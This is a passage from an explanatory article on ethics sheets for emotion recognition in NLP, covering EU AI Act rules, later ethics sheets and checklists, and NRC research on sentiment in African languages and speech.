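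Others have called for bans. The AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the social effects of AI, called for a ban on emotion recognition in decisions that affect people's lives, according to Technical.ly's *AI can now read emotions*. The European Union's two data protection bodies went further in a joint opinion quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. They called inferring a person's emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be prohibited, except for well-specified health or research purposes.

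Advice works best on people who want to avoid harm but don't know how, such as a student designing a first dataset. The insurer has a financial reason to ignore it, so a ban would be more effective than an ethics sheet for uses that Mohammad calls inappropriate. A general ban would suit other uses poorly, because it could stop the health agency as well as the insurer unless legislators wrote the exceptions well.

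### The European Union's rules and text

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes most other emotion recognition as high-risk, so developers and users must meet requirements such as human oversight.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. A system that analyses only the words of a text falls outside this definition. The article that contains the ban does not mention biometric data, but the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) apply the same limit to the ban for consistency. Under the guidelines, the ban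 covers the analysis of typing rhythm but not sentiment analysis of written text.

The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, so a court could interpret the ban more broadly. The Commission also chose a mild example, software that assesses the style or tone of an article. It did not discuss an employer who scans workers' emails for resentment, although its reasoning seems to leave that outside the ban too.

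This ban stops a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers' voices. It also stops an employer from inferring job applicants' emotions from a video interview but, as the Commission reads it, not from their written answers.

The Act's reasons do not fit this boundary well. Its preamble says that emotional expression varies across cultures, situations and even within one person, and Mohammad says the same of language. The other reason for the ban is the power that employers and schools have over people, and they have just as much power when they read emails. Mohammad's view that faces are worse evidence than words gives the boundary some support, but he does not think words are good enough evidence to judge an individual. The definition also seems to leave out inferences about groups, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes, so it offers little protection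 against the targeting of groups that concerns Floridi.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the definition and the ban in workplaces and schools unchanged but postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, including emotion recognition, to 2 December 2027. A year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

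The insurer would fall outside both the ban and the category of emotion recognition, because it reads only text and its applicants are neither its workers nor its students. But the Act separately lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, whatever data the insurer uses, so the insurer would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. Data protection law already applies. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, and treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. A regulator could apply similar reasoning to an applicant's posts.

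## Use, reception and later NRC work, 2022 to 2026

Mohammad ended his proposal with the hope that other researchers would ask, and write down, which ethical considerations apply to their tasks. There are clear examples of researchers writing their own ethics sheets and citing his, but it is much harder to show that his proposal changed how they do research.

### New ethics sheets

One new sheet came from Pennsylvania State University, in *The Sentiment Problem* (Venkit, Srinath and colleagues, 2023). Its review of 189 papers on sentiment analysis found that fewer than 5% tried to define sentiment or sentiment analysis explicitly. Of the 60 papers about applications, 31 explained the framework they used, but only two defined sentiment.

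The missing definitions matter because the meaning of "sentiment" has changed. In early work on product reviews, it meant a customer's overall opinion. Researchers who later worked on tweets also used it for feelings, and many papers treat opinion, emotion, tone and subjectivity as the same thing. Health and medicine was the most common field of application, and a method designed to find out whether customers like a camera may not measure how patients feel about a diagnosis. Venkit and colleagues also tried TextBlob, a software library that scores sentiment. It gave "I am a tall person" a score of 0 and "I am a blind person" a score of −0.50.

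They then proposed an ethics sheet, crediting Mohammad for the form. It has ten questions, in outline:

1. How does the work define sentiment?
2. What framework does it use to measure sentiment?
3. Can the public use the result, and are the training data and algorithm open?
4. Is the system mainly for people outside NLP?
5. What uses is it for?
6. Who will use it?
7. Did anyone test it for social biases?
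8. Did experts from other fields take part?
9. Did the study consider differences in culture and context?
10. What did the makers do to reduce bias?

Venkit and colleagues compare the list to a nutrition label. Makers answer its questions about a single model or study of their own, so the list is closer to a model card than to an ethics sheet in Mohammad's sense. Having makers answer also brings back the conflict of interest that he wanted to avoid. The list has no question about whether anyone should automate the task. A company that sells depression scores to life insurers could answer all ten questions honestly, naming insurers as the intended users, without considering whether insurers should have such scores.

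The list is short enough for a student to answer in an afternoon, and a reviewer could check many of the answers. But the review before it is closer to what Mohammad had in mind, because it examines how a whole field frames its task.

A research engineer at the software company Cloudera proposed AI-assisted comic book art as a task in a company blog post and wrote an ethics sheet to go with it, as Mohammad advises for new tasks. The sheet opens by disclosing the engineer's employer and experience as an amateur artist, which is the kind of information Mohammad wanted in a preface, but the engineer was still assessing their own proposal.

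Other documents serve a similar purpose under different names. Benotti and Blackburn list ethical guidelines for machine translation and text simplification, both from 2022, and for text generation, from 2017. Counting only documents called "ethics sheets" would therefore underestimate how much researchers have written about the ethics of particular tasks. But the 2017 guidelines came four years before Mohammad's proposal, so his proposal did not prompt all of this work.

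### Citations in other papers

Benotti and Blackburn cite a 2022 paper by Mohammad once, in a list of resources, without discussing it. They also worry that supervisors would teach doctoral students to write a standard ethics section, like a standard acknowledgement. Citing an ethics sheet could become part of that standard section.

*SemEval-2023 Task 12* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition in sentiment analysis for 14 African languages. Its ethics statement repeats some of the emotion sheet's main advice, such as studying broad trends instead of judging individuals, and refers readers to Saif Mohammad's work. But Mohammad is one of the paper's ten authors, so this is not evidence that anyone else has adopted his advice.

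Guo, Francoeur and colleagues (2025) devote a paragraph of the ethics statement in *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* to the emotion sheet, then warn about biased datasets, rigid norms of emotional expression and the exclusion of neurodiverse people. This paper is not fully independent either, because one of its authors, Isar Nejadgholi, works at the NRC.

Guo and colleagues engage with the sheet's content but do not say that it affected their study design. They took their six emotions from Paul Ekman and call them "basic" without discussing the sheet's objections to that word.

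### Signs of changed practice

Researchers who followed the emotion sheet would decide what their system is for and choose data to suit that purpose. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers working on speech emotion recognition do this. Their search produced 7,486 papers, of which 959 had appeared in popular journals and conferences. They drew a random sample of 108, spread across years and venues, and dropped 20 that were mainly about something else. They recorded the stated motivations, emotions and datasets in the remaining 88.

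The most common motivation was to make machines respond to people more naturally. Others included mental healthcare, emergency and customer service calls, education and entertainment. Some papers cited only earlier research and named no use.

Researchers tended to use the same data whatever their purpose. At least one of six datasets appeared in 64% of the papers, and 35% used only these. Four of the six contain acted emotions. The most popular, IEMOCAP, contains recordings of actors performing scripted and improvised scenes. It appeared in 41% of the papers, including at least one for every motivation.

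The mismatch is clearest in healthcare, which 16 papers gave as a motivation. Eleven of those papers tested their systems almost entirely on acted speech. A depressed patient may try to hide sadness, which an actor has to make audible. In many of the datasets, people other than the speakers also supplied or checked the labels, so the labels record perceived emotion.

Wong and colleagues accept that shared datasets make results easier to compare, but they object because companies may act on the results. They cite a study of patent applications for emotion recognition at work. Many of the applications treat a system's output as the truth about a person's inner state and a basis for hiring or firing. Researchers could collect better data, for example by recording people who think they are talking to a machine while a hidden person operates it. They could also choose a purpose that suits their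 existing data, such as studying how television actors portray emotion.

The study does not test the effect of Mohammad's sheet. Thirty of the 88 papers appeared before 2016, and Wong and colleagues did not compare papers from before and after the sheet. They reached one of his main complaints using a standard from Stark and Hoey, and they cite none of his work.

Ethics statements have become more common. Benotti and Blackburn found an ethics section in 23.3% of long papers at ACL 2022, about one and a half times the previous year's share. Karamolegkou and colleagues searched a wider range of papers and collected 480 statements from 2022 and 1,100 from 2023, although the number of papers also grew.

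The statements still leave out some of the public's concerns. About a quarter of the non-professionals in Karamolegkou and colleagues' survey worried about unemployment, but only ten of the 1,580 statements mention it. This is partly reasonable, because an ethics statement covers one paper, and few papers cause job losses by themselves. Jobs disappear when many organisations automate the same task, so unemployment fits better in an ethics sheet for that task.

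### The submission checklist and a guide by project stage

Conference rules may have done more than ethics sheets to make authors write about ethics. In 2022, the ACL's North American chapter required authors to complete a checklist before their papers could appear at its conference. According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the organisers based it largely on three existing checklists, none of which was Mohammad's template.

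Authors who answer "yes" to a question on ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2024) give the number of the relevant section, and those who answer "no" explain why. A "no" is not grounds for rejection, but false or misleading answers can lead to rejection without a full review. Under a rule that began with the EMNLP conference in 2025, organisers also publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

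Unlike a voluntary document, the checklist reaches every author who submits a paper. But authors submit it with a finished paper, when it is too late to choose a different task. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* illustrate the problem with a sample review, in which the reviewer objects that a paper's method could reveal that people are LGBTQIA, including some who have kept this private. The reviewer sees no way for the authors to avoid the harm and says the best they can do is promise not to release their model, data and code.

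The authors could have found this objection in an ethics sheet before anyone built the system, but only if they had looked for such a sheet. Ethics reviewers cannot examine everything either. According to the ACL recommendations, about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review. The recommendations also warn that ethics cannot be reduced to a checklist.

*The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) is a guide to research with large language models, general-purpose systems such as those behind chatbots. It is organised by project stage, from the first idea to deployment, with practical advice and tools for each. The guide recommends ethics sheets at the start, so that researchers can ask whether they should attempt a task at all. As an alternative, it suggests a self-assessment list that experts wrote for the European Commission.

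Ungless and colleagues describe ethics sheets as sets of questions to answer before a project begins. This description fits Mohammad's template, but a finished sheet also contains evidence and arguments that help people answer the questions. Venkit and colleagues similarly reduced the ethics sheet to a list of questions. A list is quicker to write and use, but each team then has to search the literature for answers.

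### Ethics sheets and general-purpose models

Mohammad's template suits a team that chooses a task, collects data and trains a model. With a large language model, a company trains the model first, and users decide later what to do with it. For instance, Guo and colleagues wrote a short prompt for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to separate what people said about a film from what they said about their own feelings, instead of training a system to do this.

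An insurer could score applicants' posts the same way, by pasting them into a chatbot. It would not be building an emotion recognition system, so it would not need the sheet's advice on choosing annotators or combining their labels. The company that trained the chatbot could use some of this advice, but it could hardly consult a separate sheet for every task its users might request.

The task is therefore a less useful unit for questions about data and method. Bias in the training text, copyright and energy use are mostly properties of the model, so documenting them once makes more sense than repeating them in hundreds of ethics sheets. Other harms come from relying on one system for many tasks. One example is the over-dependence that worried some of Karamolegkou and colleagues' respondents, which would be easy to miss in a sheet about a single task.

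Organising ethics guidance by task is still useful for deciding how to use a model. Someone has to decide whether an insurer should set prices by applicants' moods, however capable the chatbot is. A guide organised by project stage can include that question, but it will not contain the research on how poorly a person's posts reveal their feelings. A new version of the emotion sheet could help by covering dataset building in less detail and giving more guidance to organisations that use a general-purpose model.

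### NRC research on African languages and speech

NRC researchers have continued to study emotion in language, often with universities. The African competition and the Ottawa speech study are relevant to problems Mohammad had described, although neither was designed to test his ethics sheet.

Muhammad and colleagues gave 44 competing teams about 110,000 tweets that native speakers had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. Earlier competitions in the same series had mainly used languages with plenty of data. When teams could train on tweets in the language being tested, the best team averaged 71.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. For Oromo and Tigrinya, the organisers supplied no labelled training tweets, and the best average was 58.2, barely above the organisers' own average of 57.9.

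The competition widened the range of languages that researchers study, but none of the top teams was affiliated with an African institution, and the organisers called for more collaboration. Under the competition's simple labelling scheme, a tweet that was both positive and negative received only the label for the stronger sentiment, so the data cannot show mixed feelings.

Guo and colleagues studied the difference between the emotion a film is meant to produce and the emotion a viewer reports. At the University of Ottawa, 97 students each watched six short clips, chosen to produce sadness, fear, joy, disgust, surprise and anger. After each clip, they spent 30 seconds describing the scene that affected them most and how it made them feel. They also rated how strongly they felt each of the six emotions.

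The students felt the intended emotion 97% of the time but rated another emotion higher in about a fifth of cases. A dataset that labelled each recording with the clip's intended emotion would therefore often be wrong about the speaker's strongest feeling.

Guo and colleagues found the same difficulty when they trained language models on the transcripts of some students and tested them on others. From full transcripts, the best model scored 0.93 out of 1 at identifying the clip's intended emotion, but the best score for the emotions students reported was 0.78. The comparison is rough, because each clip had one intended emotion and a student could report several. Passages about the film were better for predicting the intended emotion, while passages about the student's feelings were slightly better for predicting the reported ones.

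Models that used only the sound of the voice did much worse and often gave the same one or two answers. Guo and colleagues think this is because most students spoke in a steady, neutral tone, even after clips that had strongly affected them. Call centres that want to detect customers' feelings from their voices may face the same problem.

The words may also be less informative outside the laboratory. The participants were aged 18 to 27, and 81 of the 97 were women. More importantly, the researchers had asked them to say how they felt, and people do not necessarily say how they feel in a social media post or a call to their bank.
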